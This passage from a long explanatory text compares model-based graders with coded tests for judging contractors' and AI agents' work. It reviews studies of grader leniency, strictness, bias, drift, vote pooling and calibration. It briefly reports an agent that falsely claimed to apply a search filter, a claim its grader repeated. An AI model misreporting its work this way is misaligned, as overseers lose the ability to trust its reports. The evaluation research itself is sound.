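A model-based verdict also comes from a series of steps. For the refund repair, a program assembles a prompt containing the specification, the contractor's change, a rubric and perhaps a known good solution. The model usually writes out some reasoning, then gives a verdict or score on each criterion. Another program extracts these from the model's text, and a rule combines them into a pass or a fail. The operator may run the process several times, or with several models, and pool the results.

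Model-based grading can go wrong at several steps. If the prompt leaves out the code that processes refunds, the model has to guess whether the repair works. Even with all the code, the model may apply the rubric too generously or too severely. The rule that combines scores on separate criteria can turn small errors into a wrong verdict. Pooling grades from several models does not remove mistakes that all of them make.

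### What the model can see

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated grader that OpenAI built on its GPT-5 model to judge professional work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. The grader compares a person's work with an AI model's and picks the better one or declares a tie. It can run Python, but it has no internet access, lacks some fonts and handles sounds other than speech poorly. The researchers marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable, including three software tasks that needed languages other than Python. A client whose grader can't run the software a job requires can similarly either send the job to a person or accept a guess.

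On the remaining tasks, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8%. These figures give half credit when one side declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that always declared a tie would score at least 50%. The grader's agreement rate is close to the experts' rate, but both are much closer to an uninformative grader's than the raw percentages suggest.

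The grader agreed less with the experts when it judged work by OpenAI's own more capable models. This may be partly because strong work is harder to judge, since experts also agreed less with one another about it. But the grader came closer to the experts' own level of agreement on work by other companies' models, which suggests that it favoured its own family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research linking this self-preference to how familiar a text is to the grader, not only to the model family. If that is right, a contractor who uses the same model as the client's grader may have an advantage, and switching to another company's grader might only partly remove it.

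Features unrelated to quality can also change a verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave models pairs of answers and changed one such feature at a time. They measured the share of verdicts that changed, minus the share that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. An emotional tone and added citations still changed the verdicts of five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one set of questions, both answers were correct but one was clearer. The models originally chose the clearer answer in 94% to 98% of pairs, but after changes of tone or added padding they chose it in 77% to 84%.

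Some of these reactions may be reasonable, because the citations were invented and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. The study also covers only comparisons between two answers, so a model that grades one submission at a time may react differently.

### The agreeableness study

In *Beyond Consensus* (October 2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues reported that model-based graders could be extremely lenient. They started with 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models each corrected the programs and wrote comments explaining the mistakes to the students. The same models then graded all the comments as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models as the reference standard. Labelling the output of five of those six took about 200 hours.

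In one example, a student had to swap the values of two variables and wrote `x, y = x, y`, which changes nothing. A comment telling the student to write `x, y = y, x` would be valid. A comment was invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

Most of the models recognised over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, at 53.5%, but it also recognised the fewest valid ones, at 83.8%.

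Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, which hid this leniency. A grader that passes 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones would agree with the experts about 91% of the time on this set, slightly less often than a grader that passed everything. A pass from such a grader raises the chance that a comment is valid only from 92.5% to 94%.

The study does not establish why the graders were so lenient. The instructions warned that the comments might be invalid, but also described them as the work of a teaching assistant, which may have made them more credible. The graders also saw a corrected program written by the same model that wrote the comments. If that program contained a mistake, a comment with the same mistake would have seemed consistent with it.

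The fourteen models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence from 2026 comes from other tasks. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a small check of a model-based grader on responses from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models. One criterion was whether a response gave a faithful description. The grader labelled all 105 responses faithful, which matched the researchers' labels on 102 but missed all three inaccuracies. Three cases are too few to estimate the grader's miss rate, since a grader that catches half of all inaccuracies would miss three in a row one time in eight.

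In larger studies from 2026, the share of bad work that graders passed varied widely. The verifiers in *TeamBench* passed about half of the bad submissions, while GPT-6.1-Sol marked very few of the unmet banking criteria as met. A client therefore cannot assume that a current grader passes three quarters of bad work, or that it passes very little.

### Graders that are too strict

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, found the opposite error in a university course where students write proofs. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a grader built on OpenAI's o3-mini each chose a rubric level for every part of 30 students' answers to a difficult five-part problem. Across all five parts, the two assistants chose the same level for solution quality 87% of the time, while the model matched the graduate assistant 67% of the time. On the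 last part, the assistants agreed on 28 of the 30 answers, but the model agreed with each of them on only 10.

The model often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for leaving out steps that the course did not require, and sometimes for taking a different approach from the instructor's solution. When the two assistants disagreed, by contrast, it was often because one had missed an error. A grader can therefore find faults well and still fail good work because it misjudges how much each fault matters. The study covers only one problem and one small model from early 2025, so its percentages are weak evidence about newer graders.

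Newer models show a similar pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on nine collections of work that people had graded. Seven of the collections mainly used scales with several levels, and on six of those seven, every model gave lower grades on average than the human raters did. On a collection of learners' essays, the models matched the human label exactly 14% to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time.

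Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics did not state. For example, a rubric may reserve the top level for essays with "no errors", while experienced raters still give that level to an essay with an occasional slip. A model that takes the wording literally will mark that essay down.

### What pushes a grader towards leniency or severity

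A short instruction can make a grader much stricter. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had language models grade a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had already marked each student's work, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. With neutral instructions, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 points. This comparison slightly favours the model, because averaging two people's marks removes some of their errors.

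The researchers then replaced the neutral instruction with three sentences telling the model to act as a harsh teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and never to give partial credit if a task did not run correctly. Fourteen of 17 models with openly available weights became unusable, with average errors of at least 8 points, and three of them gave almost every student zero. Most of the damage came from the two sentences about withholding credit, while the word "harsh" had little effect. The sentence about partial credit by itself made two of three models stop grading.

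That sentence contradicts a rubric that awards partial credit, but further experiments did not confirm that the contradiction caused the failures. The sentence also required something the graders could not observe, because they read the students' code without running it.

The stronger commercial models became stricter but remained usable. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 3.54 to 5.17.

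On a second exam, in machine learning, the same harsh instructions sometimes had the opposite effect. With neutral instructions, 15 of the 17 open models gave the 1,038 students too many points. The harsh instructions made ten of the models less accurate but improved the other seven, because they removed some of the excess points. An operator who adjusts the tone of a grader's instructions to suit one kind of work may therefore make the grader less accurate on another. Training the models on marked examples worked better. After Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 graded answers from both exams, harsh instructions changed their average error by at most 0.32 points, compared with as much as 20 points before training.

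Reference solutions can also make a grader stricter. Gemini Flash-Lite's scores were on average 1.78 points too low with a reference in the prompt and 3.30 points too high without one. This fits the finding that o3-mini marked down proofs that took an unfamiliar approach. A reference helps a grader detect what is missing, but it may also lead the grader to treat harmless differences as faults.

Splitting a rubric into smaller questions might seem likely to make grading more accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this at RAND, a policy research organisation. They used four collections of expert-graded work, including 48 answers about specialised biology and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. They compared five methods:

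- giving the model the whole rubric in one prompt
- having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first
- asking a separate yes-or-no question about each required item
- dividing the rubric into weighted sub-criteria
- using software to optimise the wording of the prompt

The first and simplest method was usually the most accurate. With GPT-4.1, the method's average error was 12.0% of the scale on the biology answers and 3.8% on the DNA records. Separate yes-or-no questions raised these errors to 14.4% and 8.6%. On a collection that tests whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, dividing the rubric into sub-criteria raised the error from 9.8% to 23.5%. But separate questions helped some weaker models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5%.

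Three research assistants without specialist training also graded the biology answers, with an average error of 18.7%. GPT-4.1's advantage over them was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. All the models in the RAND study are now well behind the best available, and the study's error measure does not show how many answers would fall on the wrong side of a pass mark. Rao and Callison-Burch used newer models to compare whole-rubric and criterion-by-criterion grading, and reached the same main conclusions with both methods.

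### From criterion scores to a pass

Suppose the rubric for the refund repair has ten criteria, and the grader marks a met criterion as unmet 7% of the time and an unmet criterion as met 14% of the time. These are roughly the error rates of Gemini 3 Flash on the banking criteria. If the errors are independent, the final verdict depends heavily on the rule for combining the ten marks.

| Rule for passing | Chance that a flawless repair passes | Chance that a repair with one unmet criterion passes |
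|---|---|---|
| All ten criteria met | 48% | 7% |
| At least eight criteria met | 97% | 89% |

The first rule fails half of the flawless repairs. The second passes nearly all of them, but it also passes most repairs with one fault. That may be acceptable if the fault is an untidy variable name, but not if customers still get two refunds. The client could instead require repairs to meet every essential criterion and allow some failures among the rest. A model's errors on different criteria are probably related, so the real figures would differ from these.

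The extracted score may also contradict the model's written reasoning. Habibullah and colleagues read the explanations from two of the runs that used harsh instructions. Among the submissions that received zero, 20% in one run and 43% in the other had explanations listing partial credit. A program that reads only the score would fail those students without anyone noticing the contradiction.

Sometimes the program cannot extract a verdict. In the agreeableness study, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unusable. Many were lost because the grader had to repeat each comment before judging it, and the program could not match an inexact copy to the original. If a missing verdict counts as a fail, a contractor can lose a payment because the grader made a formatting mistake.

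### Repeated runs and long sessions

A model-based grader can give different verdicts on identical work. When Lukassen and colleagues sent five language models from 2026 the same open-ended comparisons twice, the models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. They changed less than 3% on questions with definite answers.

A model-based grader, like a test, can be consistent and still wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as graders and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts were highly repeatable but strongly biased by the order of the answers. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased grader would have chosen each position about half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time.

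A grader's standards can also drift during a session if earlier submissions stay in its prompt. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reading reports from a graduate software-engineering course. In one condition, the model graded each report without any history. In the other two, it graded them in a continuous session, in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. The researchers ran each condition three times and averaged the grades.

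Grades from both continuous sessions differed significantly from those given without history, and the reports' relative standings also changed. The intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.37 between the alphabetical session and grading without history, and 0.53 between the alphabetical and reverse sessions. In a separate test on all 180 reports in the course, it was at least 0.67 between repeated runs without history. Two students with equally good reports could therefore get different grades because of where their names fall in the alphabet.

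Grading without history also matched the human graders slightly better. Of the reports that teaching assistants had graded lowest, the model put 42% in its own bottom fifth when it graded without history, compared with 33% and 25% in the continuous sessions, although these percentages are based on few reports. The researchers found no simple pattern in the drift that an operator could correct afterwards, but starting a new session for each submission avoids the problem.

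### Pooling several verdicts

Pooling verdicts from several graders works well when the graders make different mistakes. If three graders each give the wrong verdict 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time. But models often make the same mistakes, so pooling helps less.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this overlap on 1,000 items. All nine models were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. A standard formula converts the overlap into an effective number of independent graders:

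effective number = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation between two graders' errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 2.18, so the client pays for nine verdicts but gets about as much information as two independent graders would provide.

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch tested graders from several companies, but on every collection with rating scales, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human raters better than one large model did, so a varied panel can help.

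Jain and colleagues tried several ways of pooling their fourteen graders to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. They measured the largest error in that estimate across the six models with human labels.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Rejection if at least four graders object, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
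| Statistical correction using human labels for five models | 1.2 |

The repairs standardised the labels and matched comments that the graders had copied inexactly, which reduced the missing verdicts from 9.7% to 3.5%. Majority voting worked much better after the repairs, while the four-vote veto worked about as well without them. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a summary by the research group behind the study, recommends treating an output as suspect even if only a few graders object.

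All of these figures describe errors in an average. On individual comments, the four-vote veto still passed about 69% of the invalid ones, compared with 81% for majority voting, and rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. With the same veto, fourteen independent graders that each caught 25% of invalid comments and wrongly rejected 4% of valid ones would have passed about 52% of the invalid comments and rejected only 0.2% of the valid ones.

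Every grader missed the same 26% of the invalid comments, so no way of counting votes could have identified them. The researchers also used human labels to set the threshold at four objections, and another task may need a different number. The statistical correction uses the graders' known error rates to adjust the estimated share of valid comments, but it does not change the verdict on any one comment.

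Pooling repeated runs of one model is even less likely to help, because the runs share that model's tendencies. When Zhou and colleagues averaged three runs of GPT-oss-120b, the average placed 17% of the lowest-graded reports in its bottom fifth, compared with at least 24% for each run alone.

### Which older error rates no longer hold

Early studies often found that model-based graders preferred longer answers and answers in a particular position. Both biases have become much weaker. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, beyond those that changed by chance. For the five language models from 2026, the figure was at most 6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the newer models penalised it, sometimes so heavily that they rejected the better answer. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between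 length and verdict in any of their 21 models.

Newer models are also much better at recognising which of two answers is correct. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, each labelled to show which answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, released in 2024, agreed with the labels 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, agreed 96% of the time.

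On MT-Bench, which uses human experts' preferences as the reference standard, the same two models agreed with the labels 83% and 85% of the time. Better models therefore performed much better where one answer was clearly correct, but barely better where the standard was a matter of preference. Rankings also differed between the benchmarks, with Llama 3.3 70B placing fifth of 21 models on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Even the JudgeBench results do not show how well a model would judge a single submission, because a grader can correctly pick the better of two repairs when neither deserves payment.

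Switching to a cheaper kind of grader can also bring back old errors. Typed decision models, which several companies released in 2026, return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the typical language model from 2026 cost 37 times as much per verdict. But the order of the answers biased all eight decision models tested. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are modified versions of the language model Qwen3.8-27B. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the original model changed 6% of its verdicts beyond chance, while the two decision models changed 26% and 27%.

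## The same work graded by tests and by models

Tests and models can be compared fairly only when both grade the same submissions against the same reference standard. The studies in the last two sections used different work and different reference standards, so their error rates do not show which kind of grader is better. The task can affect an error rate more than the kind of grader does. In one study of AI agents that use websites, coded rules rejected 8% of the good work on one set of tasks and 88% on another.

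*AgentLTL* (2026) used a coded check and a model-based grader to judge whether the evidence in each of 1,917 records of AI agents at work supported the agent's answer. The check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the model accepted 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6%, which implies that only about 2.5% of the answers passed both. Even though both graded the same answers, such figures cannot show whether the check was too lenient or the model too strict without human verdicts for comparison.

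### Desktop software

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out tasks in desktop programs such as spreadsheets, photo managers and 3D modelling tools. People judged 120 of the finished tasks, and a model-based grader and a set of coded checks each graded them using the same checklists. The coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the model matched it on 95.

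The two graders used different evidence. The model read the agent's account of its actions, chose the steps that seemed most relevant and examined their screenshots. The checks read the software's final state from its files, databases and settings. In one task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells, but it typed both words into one. In a screenshot, this looks almost identical to the correct result, but the workbook file records what each cell contains. A screenshot of the shop's order page might also show one refund while the database holds two.

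Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The checks were wrong on only seven tasks, and even if the model was right on all seven, chance alone would produce so large a difference only about one time in 500. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, with 97.3% agreement for the checks and 92.2% for the model, but one mistaken item can reverse the verdict on a whole task.

Wei and colleagues report agreement rates but don't split the errors into false passes and false failures. In their examples of the model's mistakes, the work looked right but was wrong. This suggests false passes, but a few examples can't establish what share of the errors were false passes.

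The checks were much less accurate before a round of repairs, when they agreed with the human verdicts 85.2% of the time, only six percentage points more than the model did. To find mistakes in the checks, the researchers ran agents on 450 simpler tasks and looked for disagreements between the checks and a language model. They traced 76 disagreements to faulty checks and repaired 68 of them.

In one of these cases, an agent had correctly tagged three photos, but the check looked for the tags in a database file where the program no longer stored them. This produced an error, which the check counted as missing tags. The model judged the task correctly from the tags shown on the screen. Much of the checks' final advantage therefore came from repairs that a model had prompted.

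### Web tasks

On web tasks, tests and models made different kinds of errors but agreed with experts about equally often. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 attempts by AI agents at tasks such as shopping, finding information and updating business records. Experts labelled each attempt as successful or not, and the researchers compared those labels with the grades given by the original benchmarks' coded rules and by 12 model-based graders. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) later tested another grader, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, on the same attempts.

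The published precision and success rates are enough to work out the error rates on the main test set, which contains 1,106 attempts. The experts accepted 295 of those attempts.

| Grader | False-pass rate | False-failure rate | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | 4% | 44% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 17% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 4% | 52% | 83% |

The rules failed good work mainly because they accepted only one form of answer. In one task, agents had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed because the rule accepted only the name by itself. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake on a task to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the right box in the basket and stopped, but GPT-4o recorded a purchase.

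The rules' passes were deserved 84% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4o's, but paying only for work that passed the rules would leave nearly half of the good work unpaid. The o4-mini grader had almost the same false-pass rate as the rules and failed even more good work, so model-based graders are not always lenient. It also used a different procedure from the GPT-4o grader, so the change of model may not be the only reason it was stricter.

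The results vary more between tasks than the averages suggest. On WorkArena, a set of tasks in business software where success leaves a definite record, the rules passed 34 of 37 good attempts and no bad ones. GPT-4o passed 35 of the good attempts and two bad ones. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web and write an answer, the rules passed only one of eight good attempts, while GPT-4o passed seven. Eight attempts are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is in the same direction as in the evidence from other free-form answers.

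### Free-form answers

Tests do well on mathematics when the answer is a number or a short expression. In one comparison collected in *Checking the Checkers*, a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers on the MATH-500 problem set and passed no wrong ones. A language model failed 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones.

Rule-based checkers do much worse when a correct answer can take many forms. According to the same review, they accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general-science questions. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared two graders on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them, and a model built to check answers accepted 78.7%. The rule-based checker did worst on lists and text, and the gap between the two graders was narrower in subjects with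 many multiple-choice questions. Because a language model had judged the answers correct, some may have been wrong, and the comparison does not measure how many wrong answers each grader would accept.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models trained with the two kinds of grader. The choice of grader made little difference when answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a large difference when they were complex mathematical objects.

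Some work is so open-ended that a test can grade only part of it. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) used a language model to grade notebooks from a machine-learning course. A notebook combines code, its results, charts and written analysis. In a typical exercise, a student removes one input from a model that predicts house prices, retrains the model and explains the change in its accuracy. Several inputs are reasonable choices, and the right explanation depends on which one the student removes. A test can check that the code runs, but it can't easily determine whether the explanation is sound.

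The researchers compared the model with teaching staff but did not run tests on the same notebooks, so their results cannot show how much better or worse tests would have done. Two instructors and GPT-4.1 mini scored 26 questions from each of five students. The instructors' scores differed from each other by 0.24 points on average, and the model's differed from each instructor's by 0.15. The sample is small, and the instructors also developed the system.

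Agreement was weaker on 171 older submissions that staff had already marked. GPT-4.1's average error ranged from about 4% of the available marks on one assignment to about 20% on another. On the assignment with the largest error, its marks still correlated at 0.93 with the staff's, so it ranked the students much as the staff did, but its errors were large enough to put many students on the wrong side of a fixed pass mark.

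### AI-written simulators

Tests can also pass more bad work than models do. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, studied simulators that language models had written to answer what-if questions about processes such as loan applications. A user might ask when an application would have finished if one clerk had been absent for a morning. The graders had to decide whether to accept each answer. The correct answers came from reference programs that had been checked separately.

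The usual way to test a simulator is to run it on past inputs and check that it reproduces what happened. One simulator scored perfectly on this test even though it assumed that every applicant takes exactly one day to complete a form. Every applicant in the records had taken one day, so the faulty assumption didn't affect the score. In a hypothetical case in which one applicant finished in a second, the simulator's answer was a day late.

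Simulators written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers, and 207 of them (75%) passed the history test. The researchers' own method, Vouch, adds tests that suit the question. For example, if the question involves changing how long one applicant takes, Vouch lengthens another applicant's time and checks that the simulator's results change. Vouch accepted five of the wrong answers but declined 7.1% of the correct ones.

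A grader can accept fewer wrong answers just by accepting fewer answers, so Abdul-Muumin and colleagues compared graders at equal coverage, with each accepting the same number of answers. The model-based graders gave a confidence score with each verdict, and the researchers kept only as many of their most confident acceptances as Vouch had accepted. They matched the numbers separately for each type of process, simulator-building system and model. Any remaining difference reflects which answers a grader accepted, not how many. For a client, this is like comparing two graders that release the same number of payments.

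When both accepted the same share of 2,028 answers, 1.1% of those accepted by a grader built on Claude Haiku 5.5 were wrong, compared with 0.2% for Vouch. Using Vouch's share for the comparison could favour Vouch, but the Haiku graders did little better at other shares. On answers from the system that produced most of the errors, their error rate was never below 1.8% once they accepted more than 5% of the answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied with Vouch, but its sample of 101 answers contained at most four wrong ones.

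Haiku had a much lower false-pass rate than the ordinary history test. Using its own threshold, it accepted ten wrong answers from the same sample of 2,028. Another model accepted 46 wrong answers from that sample, so it contained at least 46, and Haiku's false-pass rate was at most 22%. The history test's rate on the full set was 75%.

Vouch's advantage over the history test depended on its designers choosing the right tests. Vouch has a specific test for changes in how often cases take one route or another, and 195 of the 277 wrong answers came from questions that made such changes. A version with only generic tests accepted 205 wrong answers, almost as many as the history test did.

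Vouch also failed when the rules of the process changed. When a team gained one worker, every simulator failed the history test and Vouch accepted nothing. Another method had Haiku read the rules and work out its own answer, and accepted the simulator's answer only if the two matched. This method accepted answers to 47.4% of the questions, and every accepted answer was correct.

### Model scores for software patches

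A client may have no good tests for a job. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to read the record of an agent's work on a software bug and estimate, without running any code, the chance that the patch is correct. Agents made 32 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, and each grader picked one attempt per task. The chosen patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests.

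When the agent used Qwen3-Coder-Max, 74.6% of the patches the SWE-RM model picked were correct. The best method that ran model-written tests reached 67.6%, hardly better than the 67.0% for a single attempt. With a smaller agent, the figures were 62.0% for SWE-RM, 54.6% for the test-based method and 51.6% for a single attempt.

This is good evidence that a trained model can outperform tests written by models. It cannot show that the model outperforms the official tests, because those tests were the reference standard. Tests also supplied the labels for its training examples, so the model may have learned to favour details that tests require but specifications don't mention.

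Picking the best of 32 patches is also a different task from deciding whether one patch deserves payment. In about 77% of comparisons between a patch that passed the official tests and one that failed, the model gave the passing patch a higher score. Paying for every patch above a fixed score would therefore lead to many mistakes. In an earlier experiment, two versions of the model were almost equally good at picking patches, but one was much worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones.

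### Access, judgement and the choice of tasks

Tests were not consistently more reliable than models in these comparisons. They were better on desktop tasks and short mathematical answers. On web tasks, they passed less of the bad work than GPT-4o did but failed much more of the good work. On simulators, the ordinary test passed most of the bad work.

Much of the gap in *OpenComputer* probably arose because the model had less evidence than the checks did, since its mistakes often involved details that a screenshot doesn't show. The comparison can't confirm this, because the model never had access to the files and databases that the checks read. The personal-assistant experiment described earlier supports the same explanation, since the grader working inside the agent's environment made far fewer errors than the one that read extracted text.

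However, more evidence does not always reduce false passes. Lù and colleagues varied what GPT-4o mini could see when it graded web tasks. With only the agent's actions and reasoning, it passed about 17% of the bad attempts. When the researchers added a screenshot of the final page, a text description of the page, or both, that rate stayed between 16% and 20%, while false failures fell from 26% to between 14% and 22%. Graders also tended to accept an agent's own account of its work. In one case, an agent falsely reported applying a search filter, and the grader repeated the claim.

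A grader may also fail to use the access it has. In the simulator study, one version of the Haiku grader could run the simulators before deciding, but it did so for only 41.8% of the answers. At equal coverage, 1.4% of the answers it accepted were wrong, while Vouch accepted no wrong answers from the same sample. For the refund repair, the client may need to require the model to look up the refund records, not just give it access to the shop's database.

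Better judgement can reduce a grader's errors even when the evidence is similar. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a new grader for web tasks that relies on screenshots, as two older graders did. One older grader passed at least 45% of bad attempts and the other at least 22%, while the new one passed between 1% and 8%. The new grader used a newer model, matched screenshots to each criterion, and avoided criteria that the task did not state. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in agreement with people to better rubrics. They did not compare the grader with coded checks, so it is unknown whether it would have closed the gap in *OpenComputer*.

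The choice of tasks also favours tests in some studies. Wei and colleagues designed their tasks around what code could inspect, and left out 17 that code could not fully check. One difficulty was judging whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two particular boxes. They kept 1,000 tasks, so restoring the 17 in proportion would add only about two to the sample of 120, too few to close a gap of 18. The earlier decision to build the whole collection around checkable outcomes probably had a larger effect. In *AgentRewardBench*, whose tasks came from five existing collections, the rules did about as well as GPT-4o on business software and much worse on open web questions.

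## Measuring a grader's error rates before relying on it

Because error rates vary so much between tasks, a client has to measure them on the work that the grader will receive. The client asks experts to judge a sample of submissions and compares their judgements with the grader's. The sample and the experts' judgements together are called a *calibration set*.

### Building a calibration set

Suppose a marketplace uses a model-based grader to decide which of thousands of small software repairs to pay for. The calibration set should come from the repairs that contractors submit there, not from benchmarks or practice exercises. If the marketplace hasn't used a grader this way before, it can run the grader for a trial period while people still decide which repairs to pay for.

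The marketplace also needs to keep these submissions separate from any that its staff use to tune the grader's instructions, because a grader usually does better on cases its designers have studied than on new ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that tools for building model-based graders rarely separate the two.

A random sample may contain too few bad submissions to measure false passes well. If 90% of repairs are good, a sample of 200 will include only about 20 bad ones, and only those 20 provide evidence about false passes. The marketplace can find more by labelling extra submissions that the grader failed, since bad work is more common among them, but it must then weight the results. Suppose the grader passed 600 of 1,000 repairs and failed 400, and experts label 80 from each group. They find 20 bad repairs among the passes and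 70 among the fails. Without weighting, the false-pass rate would be 20 out of 90, or 22%. But each labelled pass represents 7.5 repairs, and each labelled fail represents only 5. The grader therefore passed about 150 bad repairs and failed about 350, so its false-pass rate is about 30%.

Experts should label the work without seeing the grader's verdict. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the reference standard, the model's measured performance rose significantly. Software experts may be harder to sway, because themes in a conversation leave more room for interpretation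 than whether a refund works, but hiding the verdict takes almost no effort.

After experts have recorded their own judgements, the model's output can help find their mistakes. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts reveal about their speakers, shows annotators the model's output only after their first judgement. An expert also reviewed a set of texts chosen mainly because the model and the annotators had disagreed. On those texts, the labels the annotators had originally applied were usually right, but in many categories they had missed about half of the cases, some of which the model had found. The annotators had been working through more than 10,000 items. They probably missed a smaller share of cases on texts where they and the model agreed.

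Usually, two experts label each submission separately and a third settles their differences. Rechecking the experts' labels only where they disagree with the grader favours the grader, because it corrects expert mistakes that count against the grader but misses cases where the experts and the grader are both wrong. A fairer check also includes a random sample of the cases where they agree. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) included both kinds of case when planning a second review of patches written by AI coding agents, although the reviewer was another language model.

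### Correcting the share of work that passes

An imperfect grader usually gives the wrong impression of how much work is good. A standard remedy comes from medicine. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For a grader, the Rogan-Gladen correction is:

true pass share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

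The true pass share is the share of submissions that deserve to pass, which is the base rate *b*. The formula follows in two lines, because every pass goes either to good work or to bad work:

observed share = *b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity)

observed share + specificity − 1 = *b* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Dividing both sides of the second line by the last bracket, which is Youden's J, gives the correction.

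Suppose the marketplace's grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 60% of submissions. The corrected share of good submissions is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 0.3 ÷ 0.6, which is 50%. Of 1,000 submissions, 500 would be good and 500 bad. The grader would pass 450 of the good ones and 150 of the bad ones, or 600 in all.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, use this correction and add a confidence interval. Both the batch and the calibration set are samples, so both contribute uncertainty:

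variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *b*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀) ÷ *m*₀ + *b*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ J²

Here *p* is the share of the *n* graded submissions that passed, *q*₀ is the specificity measured on *m*₀ bad submissions, and *q*₁ is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ good ones. The 95% interval is the corrected share plus or minus about 1.96 standard deviations, after small adjustments that make it more accurate for small samples.

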